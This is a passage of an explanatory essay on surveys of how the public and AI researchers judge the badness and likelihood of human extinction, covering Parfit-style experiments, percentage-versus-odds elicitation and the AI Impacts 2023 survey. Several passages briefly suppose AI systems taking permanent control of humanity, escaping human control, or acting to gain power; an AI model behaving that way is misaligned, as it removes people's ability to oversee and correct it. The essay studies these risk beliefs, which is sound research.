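| People die, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The researchers used zebras to weaken sympathy for individual victims, because they thought such sympathy might draw attention away from the future. More people did find extinction uniquely bad in this version. But conservation campaigns have taught people to care about a species as a whole, so using zebras may have changed how people thought about the loss as well as how much they pitied the victims.

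In the sterilization version, humanity would end without anyone being killed. Still, 53% of the British participants and 71% of the Americans thought the step from nobody to 80% being sterilized made the greater difference, perhaps because they counted the people who would be unable to have children. The share who instead chose the step from 80% to everyone was clearly higher than in the unprompted version in Britain, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance in the United States (p = 0.059).

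In the reminder version, the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences and pointed out that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from extinction. In both countries, this doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, which is the best evidence that many had not been thinking about the future. However, asking people to consider something also hints that the researchers find it important. The researchers could have tested how easily any reminder changes people's answers by asking some participants to remember the victims' suffering instead.

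These results give the avoidance hypothesis little support. If the thought of mass death kept people from thinking about humanity's future, removing the deaths should have raised the share most. But the reminder raised it at least as much without removing any deaths.

In the utopia version, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression unless everyone died. This version also made recovery certain and mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. The results show that most people will call extinction uniquely bad if enough is at stake, but because several details changed at once, they don't show which ones persuaded people.

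The follow-up question excluded everyone who had ranked the outcomes differently, including 17% of the British participants in the unprompted version. Some of them may have preferred extinction to surviving a near-extinction catastrophe. If everyone excluded is counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British figures fall to 19% in the unprompted version and 67% in the utopia version, which is still a large difference.

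Schubert and colleagues also put the question to 71 people who thought the most important cause was reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Without any prompt, 24 of the 28 who answered the follow-up question (86%) found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that this judgment may be a key reason people devote themselves to the work. But the participants came from effective altruism and existential risk groups, where Parfit's argument is well known, so some may have formed the judgment after taking up the cause.

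### Forgetting the future or giving it less weight

Schubert and colleagues think that people partly neglect the long-term consequences. Warren, editor of the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, goes a little further, writing that the results suggest "cognitive biases". On this reading, the default answer is a form of scope insensitivity, because an enormous number of future lives doesn't change it.

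The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that humanity's future could hold at least 10^16 lives. If w is the weight of one future life relative to one present life, extinction is uniquely bad when

1.6 billion + w × 10^16 > 6.4 billion

which is true for any w above about one two-millionth. Nor would it take much sensitivity to large numbers. With an exponent of 0.3 in the power function for lives, extinction would still seem about 70 times as bad as the smaller catastrophe if people counted all 10^16 lives equally. So people who give the default answer are not just shrinking a huge number. They leave future lives out of the count, give them almost no weight, or don't expect nearly so many.

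Some philosophers defend giving no weight to people who would never exist. According to Jan Narveson, morality is about making people happy, and we can be neutral about creating more happy people. One basis for this is the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist cannot lose anything. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, which asks what principles individuals could reasonably reject. She accepts pain, death and psychological trauma among existing people as reasons against extinction, but not the absence of future people or the loss of civilization. On such views, the default answer is correct.

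Other philosophers disagree. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue that the theories of Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, who reached a similar conclusion, do not rule out that possible people have a claim to exist. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes another view, held by Frick among others, that humanity itself is worth conserving. Fanciullo attributes to Samuel Scheffler the related idea that our reasons to prevent extinction go beyond the goodness of future lives. People could find extinction uniquely bad without believing that it wrongs the unborn, just as they can mourn a dying language without believing that its unborn speakers have been wronged.

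The data alone can't show that the respondents were wrong, because no survey can settle this dispute. Their change of mind after a prompt doesn't show it either, since someone who had assumed that the survivors would starve, or that the future would be mediocre, learned something relevant from the utopia version. In the preliminary survey, people who expected a better future tended to consider extinction worse (r = 0.51), which is reasonable.

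Schubert and colleagues also found that people who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. They suggest that careful thought may lead to that conclusion, but people who do well on such tests could also differ in education or values, and philosophers who have thought about the matter for decades still disagree.

Inconsistent answers would be better evidence of error. People make a mistake if they agree that future lives count about as much as present ones, that there would be very many good future lives, and that the survivors would recover, but still say that the first 80% of deaths make the greater difference. The 23% of British participants who gave this answer in the utopia version had read that recovery was certain and the future excellent, but their answers don't show whether they made this mistake or gave future lives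 little weight.

### Do people think new lives count?

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether the public shares Narveson's neutrality. It asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of one million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, and to judge whether adding one more person would improve it. On a scale where 4 meant no change and 7 meant much better, the average was 5.1 for an extremely happy person and 3.1 for an extremely unhappy one. A second experiment, with 369 people, gave similar results for an empty world and for one with 10 billion people. On average, people thought creating a happy person was good, which counts against the idea that most of the public is neutral.

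In another experiment, though, people preferred a civilization of 10,000 happy people to one of 1,000 but slightly preferred 1 billion to 10 billion, even though they had accepted that neither would run short of space or resources. People who think this way may value humanity's survival and still see little gain in trillions of extra lives. When happiness and suffering were extreme, people also said on average that about 75% of a world's population would have to be happy for it to be better than no world at all. Someone who doubts that the future will meet this standard has a reason not to weigh its loss heavily.

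Reinstein summarizes two expert reviews of this research for The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of published work. One reviewer was only weakly confident that people reject neutrality, because people's answers may depend on which populations they compare. The other objected that an average of conflicting moral views may not be a view anyone holds.

Concern for future generations is weak evidence about how bad people think it would be if there were none. Law and Syropoulos (2026) report that most Americans, whatever their politics, say they care about people living centuries from now. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) estimated that about a quarter of the US population shows extreme concern for near and distant generations alike. But one can care about people who will live in the year 3000 without thinking it matters whether anyone is alive then. Narveson, for example, could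 say that their suffering counts as much as ours and remain neutral about whether they are born.

In six studies with 4,878 participants, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) found that people who scored higher on a scale of concern for the distant future tended to judge extinction more negatively.

### Extinction against healthcare and schools

No other team appears to have published a direct replication of the five-version experiment. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five follow-up studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China. In three samples, 66% to 70% of people said that extinction within about a century would be bad, and at most 9% said it would be good. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society.

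That support weakened when people had to choose between goals. Another 251 Americans ranked eight goals, and extinction prevention came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transportation and car crashes. Its average rank was 5.3, but people disagreed strongly. The standard deviation was 2.7, compared with the 2.3 expected if people had ranked the goals at random. Answers must have clustered towards both ends of the list, with many people putting extinction prevention near the top and even more putting it near the bottom.

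Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve the highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, well above people's median estimates of the actual risk, which were 5% and 15%.

In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group. Even 9.5% is very high for anyone who counts lives equally. Extinction would kill 8,000 times as many people as live in the city, so a person who would give the city's risk top priority at 50% should do the same for extinction at about 0.006%. But priorities also depend on what money can achieve, and a person might put healthcare first because its benefits are more certain.

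The lower threshold did not change people's priorities. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour current issues such as healthcare) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the group that had considered the city averaged 0.64 and the control group 0.54, too close to count as a difference. However, the comparison with a city concerned only the number of deaths and did not remind anyone of future generations, so it can't show whether such a reminder would change priorities.

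In a further experiment with 568 Americans, some received 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of an outcome by its value. The training made no difference to their priorities either, although their median estimate of the risk was 5%, compared with 12% in the control group. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but this seems doubtful because their control groups favoured opposite priorities in two similar surveys. Untrained people in this experiment averaged −0.68, meaning they favoured current issues, whereas the control group in the city experiment, two months earlier, had favoured preventing extinction. The earlier group had just imagined a risk that would kill the whole world, while the later one had begun by estimating how likely extinction was. The samples may also have differed in other ways.

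### Badness, priority and AI

In Parfit's comparison, people suppose that a catastrophe happens, so the results can't explain why anyone's estimate of AI risk is low or high. They may help explain why some people, like Carla in the earlier example, consider the risk substantial but still put other problems first. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common reason people gave for rejecting the Center for AI Safety's call to make AI extinction risk a global priority was that other priorities were more important. Only 5% of the responses said AI would be incapable of causing harm, and 3% dismissed the fear as science fiction. The statement was about priorities, which probably encouraged people to answer in those terms.

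How much people care about the lost future also affects how bad they think disempowerment would be. If AI took permanent control but left everyone alive, a person who judges catastrophes by their death toll would consider this far less bad than extinction, while someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term potential might see the two as almost equally bad. A survey question that combines extinction and disempowerment suits the second person much better than the first.

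## The same public asked in percentages and in odds

Coleman and colleagues' American respondents put the chance of human extinction this century at a median of 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, got the same figure from 912 college graduates. When it asked the same sample again for odds instead of a percentage, the median fell to 1 in 15 million.

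The institute ran the survey alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists estimated threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The graduates, who served as a comparison group, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the specialists. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, recalled wondering whether the institute could simply have asked random people on the internet, in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024).

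In the follow-up, participants first saw ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | The same in odds | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
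| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance amounts to about 530. A government would treat extinction as its most urgent problem if it relied on the first figure, but would rank it below road safety if it relied on the second.

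The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second, so the ratio hardly changed. A ratio of medians can differ from the ratio a typical respondent would give, but this suggests that people had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other dangers and only a very loose idea of the size of the danger.

### What could have moved the answers

The follow-up changed the format, added the reference events and asked people a question they had already answered. Some of them may have taken the repetition as a hint that their first answer was wrong. The institute did not randomly assign people to the two versions, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

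One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number that a person has just seen or started from. A commenter on the institute's announcement argued that people are used to percentages between 1 and 99 and pick a low number from that range when they think something is very unlikely. Odds usually come up in connection with rare events such as winning the lottery. The commenter added that a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low and a 1 in 1,000 chance feels high, although they are equal.

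Anchoring on the range from 1 to 99 can't be the whole explanation. In the same survey, the public's median for extinction by AI before 2030 was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, so at least half of the respondents were willing to give a percentage far below 1. They may still have gone straight to 1% or 2% once the date was distant enough for the risk to seem real.

People may also use a figure such as 5% loosely to mean "very unlikely". Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris an example from a New York Times podcast, in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. As Karger recalled it, Khan said she was optimistic, and when the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she answered that it was more like 15%. People can offer 15% as a reassuring number in conversation even if they would never board a plane with a 15% chance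 of crashing.

The 5% figure overstates what people think because they anchor on percentages and use them loosely. The 1 in 15 million figure may be too low because of the reference events. Most of the examples the institute has quoted from its list are rare, and a participant who reads about lightning and newborns becoming president may conclude that the researchers expect an answer in the millions. The institute later repeated the exercise without the rarest events, and Karger reported that several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They seem to have treated the list as a scale from likely to unlikely and put extinction at the bottom, so they would have answered 1 in 10,000 if that had been the lowest probability listed.

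Some participants may have misread the odds. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people who compare 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 sometimes take the larger denominator for the larger risk. A participant who made this mistake would enter a huge X to express alarm. The reference list probably prevented most such errors, since it gave a coin flip as 1 in 2, but researchers can't identify the rest when participants fill in X themselves.

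Readers of the announcement disagreed about whether the odds format or the rare example events lowered the estimates more, and one reader proposed an experiment to test this. Some participants would see rare events as percentages, such as death by lightning at 0.0003%. Others would see odds, but only for fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or a death in a car accident (1 in 100). If the format matters most, the second group should give tiny answers and the first should stay near 5%. If the rare events matter most, the results should be reversed. Random assignment would also avoid the problem of asking the same people twice.

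### Why neither number is what people believe

The second answer may not be the more considered one, even though participants had something to compare extinction with. Comparisons can help. During the interview, Karger asked the host for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. The host first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the odds of death by lightning are about 1 in 300,000, the host reasoned that stings probably kill more people and revised the guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. The comparison worked because the host knew something about both causes of death, and because records existed to check the answer against. Karger added that nobody yet knows whether such comparisons improve forecasts on average.

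In this example, the lightning figure raised the estimate, so a rare reference event doesn't always lower people's estimates. The effect depends on whether they think the event in question is more or less likely than the reference event. Most of the public evidently thought extinction was less likely than the events on the list, but they had no records to help them work out how much less.

Taken literally, 1 in 15 million is also hard to defend. If the risk stayed at that level in every 78-year period, humanity would last more than a billion years on average, which is longer than animals have existed. Few respondents can have meant that. The 5% figure implies an average of about 1,500 years, which would surprise most people too, although someone could consistently expect this century to be more dangerous than later ones.

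More likely, many respondents had no number in mind before the institute asked for one. They believed something like "possible, but I don't expect it", and then chose a figure that suited the format of the question. If so, a better question wouldn't reveal their real probability, because they never had one. Other respondents may have had a definite view, and the medians don't show how many did.

The public's answers vary even when the format stays the same. An earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities also asked about extinction from AI by 2100 and found a median of around 15%, compared with the institute's 2%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The samples differed, since the institute recruited only graduates, but a writer could use these figures to argue either that the public is worried or that it isn't.

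### Would specialists change their answers too?

When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, the institute had not tried the odds format on specialists or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the specialists had already formed views on the risks and superforecasters are used to translating between percentages and odds. The employee also said the size of the effect on the public had surprised the team.

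The reader who had raised anchoring agreed that the effect would shrink but asked by how much. Suppose the odds format lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and specialists' by a factor of 10,000. Both drops would be far smaller than the public's. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the specialists' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000, which would make the specialists slightly less worried than the superforecasters. These factors are invented, but nobody has the data to rule them out.

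The individual answers from the tournament offer some indirect evidence, because answering in percentages did not stop some superforecasters from giving minute probabilities. At least a tenth of the 88 superforecasters, including those who answered exactly zero, put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 below 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. Excluding the zeros, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. The 29 AI specialists were closer together. Apart from two outliers, they ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, although their answers for extinction by 2030 spread over a factor of roughly 10 billion.

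A wide spread isn't evidence of a format effect, because everyone used the same format and people can differ this much for ordinary reasons, such as opposite views on how soon AI will become powerful. The data do show that many superforecasters can express tiny probabilities without help. It remains unclear how people near the median arrived at figures such as 0.5% or 3%. Some surely worked them out, but others may have been doing what the public did.

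The superforecasters' past success doesn't settle the matter. Many of them earned their records in government-funded tournaments, where the organisers deliberately chose questions they expected to have probabilities between 10% and 90%. A forecaster can do very well on such questions without ever having to decide between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since compared superforecasters, specialists and the educated public on 38 near-term questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well, and both clearly beat the public. This is a reason to give the public's numbers less weight, but the questions did not test judgment of very rare events. Within the public sample, people who did better on the near-term questions tended to give lower estimates of existential risk. If low estimates came mainly from a refusal to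 face facts, we would expect the people who gave them to be worse forecasters, unless they refuse only when thinking about extinction.

### Better ways to ask

The institute holds that researchers don't yet know how to elicit small probabilities. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with the institute about the future of the tournament, Morris (2023) says that people usually treat a very small chance as zero, but treat it as much bigger than it is when asked to think about it. A survey of extinction risk asks people to think about it, so their answers may overstate the risk while their everyday behaviour ignores it. The same could happen with any remote possibility, including a pleasant one such as winning a lottery, so a person who says 5% to a pollster and never thinks of the matter again isn't necessarily in denial.

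Morris also discusses what follows if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. Some supporters of the precautionary principle, which favours caution where a possible harm is grave and uncertain, argue that we should then treat every estimate of 0.000001% as if it were 0.001%. Stan Pinsent disagreed in a comment on the post. He thought people were more likely to say 0.001% when they meant something far smaller than to make the reverse error, because they seldom think about chances as small as one in 100 million. If Pinsent is right, ordinary surveys exaggerate how likely the public thinks extinction is, whereas the avoidance hypothesis requires them to understate it.

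The post proposed testing whether skilled forecasters judge rare events consistently, and whether they judge them accurately in simulated worlds where the researchers know the answer. It also suggested asking people only whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. Pinsent suggested having people first choose a range, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. Both methods spare people from having to invent a number. But they have the same problem as the reference list, since the familiar risk or the choice of ranges can anchor people's answers. Researchers would need to vary the starting point and see whether the answers change.

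By the time of the interview, Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment on events with known frequencies. Karger reported early signs that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others, but only a few hundred people had taken part and the result might not hold up. Even if it did, a method that works for lightning and falling fridges might fail for an event that has never happened. Karger hoped to reduce this problem with intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now.

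The Forecasting Research Institute still publishes its main estimates as percentages. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard of forecasts by AI models, launched in September 2026. The models' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050 was 6%, compared with 2% from a panel of human experts who had answered a similar question a few months earlier. The models learned from human writing, which includes many arguments about AI risk and many round percentages, so their estimates aren't free of human habits. The gap is therefore weak support for the avoidance hypothesis, even though a language model presumably has no death of its own to fear.

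### Death anxiety beside a factor of 750,000

The institute's new question changed the median by a factor of 750,000, which is far larger than the ninefold difference in the judges' bonds. If fear of death lowers people's estimates by a third, then without it the public would have said 7.5% instead of 5%, or 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 15 million. Nobody could detect that distortion from either survey, because the choice of format matters so much more.

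Trippenbach and colleagues read the public's low estimates as a sign of psychological barriers. A critic of AI safety campaigns could equally cite the 5% figure as proof that the campaigns have frightened people excessively. Both inferences need a reason to think that the chosen format gives the right number. The same caution applies to Coleman and colleagues' finding that Americans would give extinction top priority only if its probability reached 30% (the median answer). Respondents gave that threshold as a percentage too, and might have set it at 1 in 1,000 if they had just read about lightning.

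Participants who picked the lowest number on the list are harder to interpret. Karger thought they might be badly calibrated or might only mean that the risk is very low. They might also be dismissing a thought they dislike. Researchers could investigate this by also asking about a harmless but far-fetched event, such as the discovery of a living dinosaur. People who choose the lowest number for both events are probably using it to express disbelief. If participants chose it only for extinction, and did so more often after a reminder of death, avoidance would become a serious explanation.

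A randomized experiment can still measure the effect of death anxiety if both groups answer in the same format. Medians or logarithms would summarize the answers better than a plain average, which one person can dominate. If 99 people answer 1 in 15 million and one answers 1 in 20, the average is about 1 in 2,000, which is close to nobody's answer. Running the experiment in both formats would also help, because a reminder of death that lowered percentages but left odds unchanged would more likely have affected how people use percentages than what they believe.

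Karger also raised the possibility that people's views on what to do might stay the same however researchers ask for the probability. If people who had just written 5% supported regulating AI as strongly as people who had just written 1 in 15 million, campaigners would have little reason to worry about either number.

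## The survey of 2,778 AI researchers

AI researchers gave a median answer of 5%, the same as the Forecasting Research Institute's college graduates, although the researchers were asked only about AI. In January 2024, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, explain that they randomly assigned respondents different versions of the extinction question, so their data show how much experts' answers depend on the wording.

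### Who took part

In October 2023, the team emailed everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI research venues, five conferences and a journal. It had 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question. The team offered each participant $50 because more people had replied in a pilot when offered money.

The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts kept it vague so that worried researchers wouldn't volunteer in disproportionate numbers. The vagueness also helps test the avoidance hypothesis because, unlike the Harvard book talk, the email gave people who couldn't bear to think about extinction little reason to stay away. However, the invitation linked to earlier surveys, so a few people may have guessed that this one would ask about risk.

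AI Impacts ran similar surveys in 2016 and 2022, the second with 738 respondents from two of the six venues. It ran another in 2024, but the 2023 results still appear to be the latest it has published. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 that the 2024 results were "coming soon". In March 2026, Kestin and Soares were still comparing their Harvard audience with the researchers surveyed in 2023.

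### Three versions of one question

The basic question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent ...". A second version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third added "within the next 100 years" to the basic question. About half of the researchers received the basic question, and a quarter received each of the others.

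| Version | 2022: median | 2022: mean | 2022: people | 2023: median | 2023: mean | 2023: people | 2023: gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 149 | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 10% | 20.5% | 162 | 10% | 19.4% | 661 | 51% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 655 | 41% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers.

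The second version of the question covers only cases where humans lose control of an AI and it destroys them. The basic question already includes those cases, so the second outcome can't be more likely, yet its median was twice as high in both years. The 100-year limit also narrows the basic question, but the median didn't change.

Different researchers answered each version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Someone who said 10% for loss of control might have said 15% for AI advances in general. But the team assigned the versions at random, so if the wording had no effect and people reasoned consistently, the group asked the narrower question should have given answers no higher than the others did.

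The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the loss-of-control version raised the share of respondents who said 10% or more only from 47% to 51%. This small change was enough because few people gave a figure between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other once half of the group says 10% or more. In the group with the basic question, the median was 5% and 53% answered below 10%, which means at most about 3% can have given a figure between the two.

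Both changes in wording had modest effects, but the medians exaggerate the effect of mentioning loss of control and hide the effect of the time limit. The other columns give a better idea of their size. Mentioning loss of control raised the mean by 3.2 percentage points, and a gap that large would appear by chance in fewer than one survey in a hundred. The time limit lowered the mean by 1.8 points, which could be chance, but it also cut the share who said 10% or more by about six points, which is less likely to be chance.

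### Why a part can seem likelier than the whole

An event can seem more likely when someone spells out how it could happen, an effect psychologists call unpacking. A driver wondering whether the car will start on a cold morning may not think of the battery until a passenger mentions it. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a case much like the one in the survey. They asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people, and others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though the first group's question already included floods caused by a California earthquake.

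"Future AI advances" similarly covers many possibilities, including engineered viruses, wars between automated armies, and loss of control. Suppose a researcher would put 6% on loss of control and 4% on everything else after thinking about each. The consistent answer to the basic question is about 10%. But if "AI advances" makes the researcher think of chatbots and medical scans, with only a faint idea of how either could end in disaster, the researcher may write 5%.

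Another possible explanation is that some people read the second version as asking how likely extinction would be if humans couldn't control advanced AI. A high answer to that question is consistent with a low answer to the basic one. Researchers could test the two explanations by asking one group for the probability of each route to extinction and another group for the total. If the separate answers added up to much more than the total, unpacking would be the better explanation.

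Either way, the result fits poorly with the avoidance hypothesis. An AI that humans can't control is a more definite threat than "AI advances", so people who avoid the thought of extinction should have given lower estimates when the question described it more plainly, but the estimates went up. A defender of the hypothesis could say that the basic question let people avoid thinking about the worst case until the second version forced them to. But people also forget what a question leaves out when the subject is car batteries, which they have no reason to avoid thinking about.

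### Does a century make a difference?

People sometimes give much the same probability for a short period as for a long one, an error called neglect of time span. If a river has a 5% chance of flooding a town in any century, its chance of doing so at least once in a thousand years is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

so someone who said 5% for both periods would be making a mistake. Someone who gives the same answer for AI "within the next 100 years" and for AI at any time may be making it too.

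Researchers could ignore the time limit if they expected AI to surpass us well within the century and either destroy humanity soon afterward or never do so. The survey asked in two ways when AI would surpass us. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Another group estimated the same for every *occupation*, and their forecast reached 50% in 2116.

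If the researchers' real view is closer to 2047, most of the danger falls before the hundred-year limit in 2123, and similar answers to the two questions make sense. If it is closer to 2116, nearly half of their probability for full automation falls after 2123, and the answers should have differed more. Grace and her co-authors don't know why the two forecasts are almost 70 years apart, so the survey can't show whether respondents neglected time.

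There is slight evidence that the time limit mattered to people with low estimates. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points without the limit and 19.9 with it. The upper quartile was probably 20% in both groups, while the lower quartile was 1% without the limit and 0.1% with it. The medians would not show this difference. A better test would randomly assign people to periods of 10, 100 or 1,000 years, because such large differences should noticeably change the answers of anyone who takes the length into account.

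Replacing "tasks" with "occupations", along with a few differences in the surrounding questions, moved the forecast by 70 years, far more than any change of wording moved the extinction estimates. The answer format also mattered. Respondents who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task gave answers equivalent to 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34. Experts' answers about AI are unstable even on subjects that don't involve death, so unstable answers about extinction are not evidence of a special difficulty with death.

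### Five outcomes that add up to 100%

Nearly everyone in the survey answered another question that mentioned extinction. Respondents had to assume that machines would eventually do every task better than people, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, compared with nearly 17% across the three direct questions.

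Some respondents probably did contradict themselves here. The question about extremely bad outcomes covered more than extinction or disempowerment and assumed that very powerful AI would exist, so its average should have been higher. A respondent might have expected a weaker AI to wipe out humanity first, or might not have considered disempowerment extremely bad. But it seems unlikely that enough people held such views to make the average for extinction or disempowerment nearly twice as high.

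Unpacking also explains this difference, though in the opposite direction. The direct question named only the catastrophe, while the five-outcome question also named four alternatives, and every point a researcher gave to flourishing or "more or less neutral" left one fewer for the other outcomes. A person who avoids thinking about extinction could have done so equally well in both questions, since the word appeared in both.

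### Looking for signs of denial

If the subject were too painful, some people would probably have skipped it or closed the survey when it came up. About 95% of all respondents answered one of the three direct questions, and the same share reached the end. If all of the missing 5% had been too frightened to answer and would have said 10% or more, the share giving such answers to the basic question would rise from 47% to about 50%, leaving the median on the edge between 5% and 10%. Nothing suggests that this happened. The question people skipped most was about when AI could replace AI researchers, and 10% of those who saw it left it blank. They may have skipped it because the subject was painful, or because it asked for three separate numbers of years.

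In 2022, only 73% of respondents finished the survey, so more frightened people could have dropped out. Yet the answers to the two extinction questions that AI Impacts asked in both years were almost the same.

Denial could also take the form of a firm zero. The spans of the answers suggest lower quartiles of 1% or less, so at least a quarter of the researchers probably gave an estimate that low. Grace thinks that many people who entered 0% or 1% meant a tiny fraction of a percent. People also rounded higher up the scale, since almost nobody gave an answer between 5% and 10%. People usually express a vague opinion by rounding to 1, 5, 10 or 20. Still, if researchers denied the danger, they should have ruled out the extremely bad outcome more often than they would on the evidence. One rough check is whether they ruled out the extremely good outcome equally often. AI Impacts has published the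 anonymous answers, so anyone can make this comparison. Both extremes were given some chance by 64% of the researchers.

The optimists' answers are harder to explain as denial. In the survey, 68% of the researchers thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad. Finucane's experiments on benefits and risks would lead us to expect people who like a technology to play down its dangers, but 48% of these optimists still put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome, so this group evidently didn't need to ignore the danger to stay hopeful.

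Three patterns fit the avoidance hypothesis better. One concerns eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043. Large majorities expected systems that find unexpected ways to achieve goals (82%) and that often surprise people (69%). Taking actions to gain power was the only trait the median researcher considered less likely than not. Grace and colleagues note that this is arguably the most sinister of the eleven and a key step in arguments for extinction. People in denial might well accept every premise except the one that leads to the frightening conclusion. However, researchers in 2023 had often seen AI surprise people but had rarely seen it seek power, so extrapolating from experience would produce the same ranking.

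Second, the risk estimates hardly rose. Between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier. The mean answer to the basic extinction question rose by only half a percentage point, and the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Researchers seem to have come to expect AI sooner without becoming more afraid of it. Psychic numbing might explain this, but the researchers might also have thought that an earlier arrival doesn't make AI more dangerous, or found the new chatbots easier to control than they had feared.

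Some 55% of researchers said that concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", although about half of the sample put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. This could be a defence, in which researchers dismiss a worry they privately share. The answers could also be consistent, because the question didn't specify which concerns it meant. A researcher could take the loss-of-control argument seriously and still think that most people's idea of AI comes from films.

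### Five percent and what to do about it

If the researchers were numb in Lifton's sense, it would show in what they wanted done about the risk. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and 70% of the researchers wanted it prioritised more than at present, while 8% wanted less. The share who wanted more was larger than the 58% who gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

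This support is weaker evidence than it looks. The definition of safety research included making algorithms understandable and policy research on spreading the benefits of AI, and for half of the respondents the examples also included reducing bias. Someone who sees no chance of extinction could want more of that work. Respondents could also say society should do more without having to choose between priorities. A more demanding question first summarized the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those who read it, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable.

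The researchers also split over how fast AI should advance in the next five years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that 35% would be most optimistic about humanity's future with slower progress and 38% with faster progress. Someone who sees a 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe can still want faster progress. The same researchers gave an extremely good outcome a median probability of 10% and a mean of 23%, and a person can believe that a delay would postpone cures for diseases without making AI any safer. Others may have thought a problem important but too hard to make progress on, since 57% rated Russell's problem as harder than other problems in AI. David, in the earlier example, might give the same reasons for contributing nothing.

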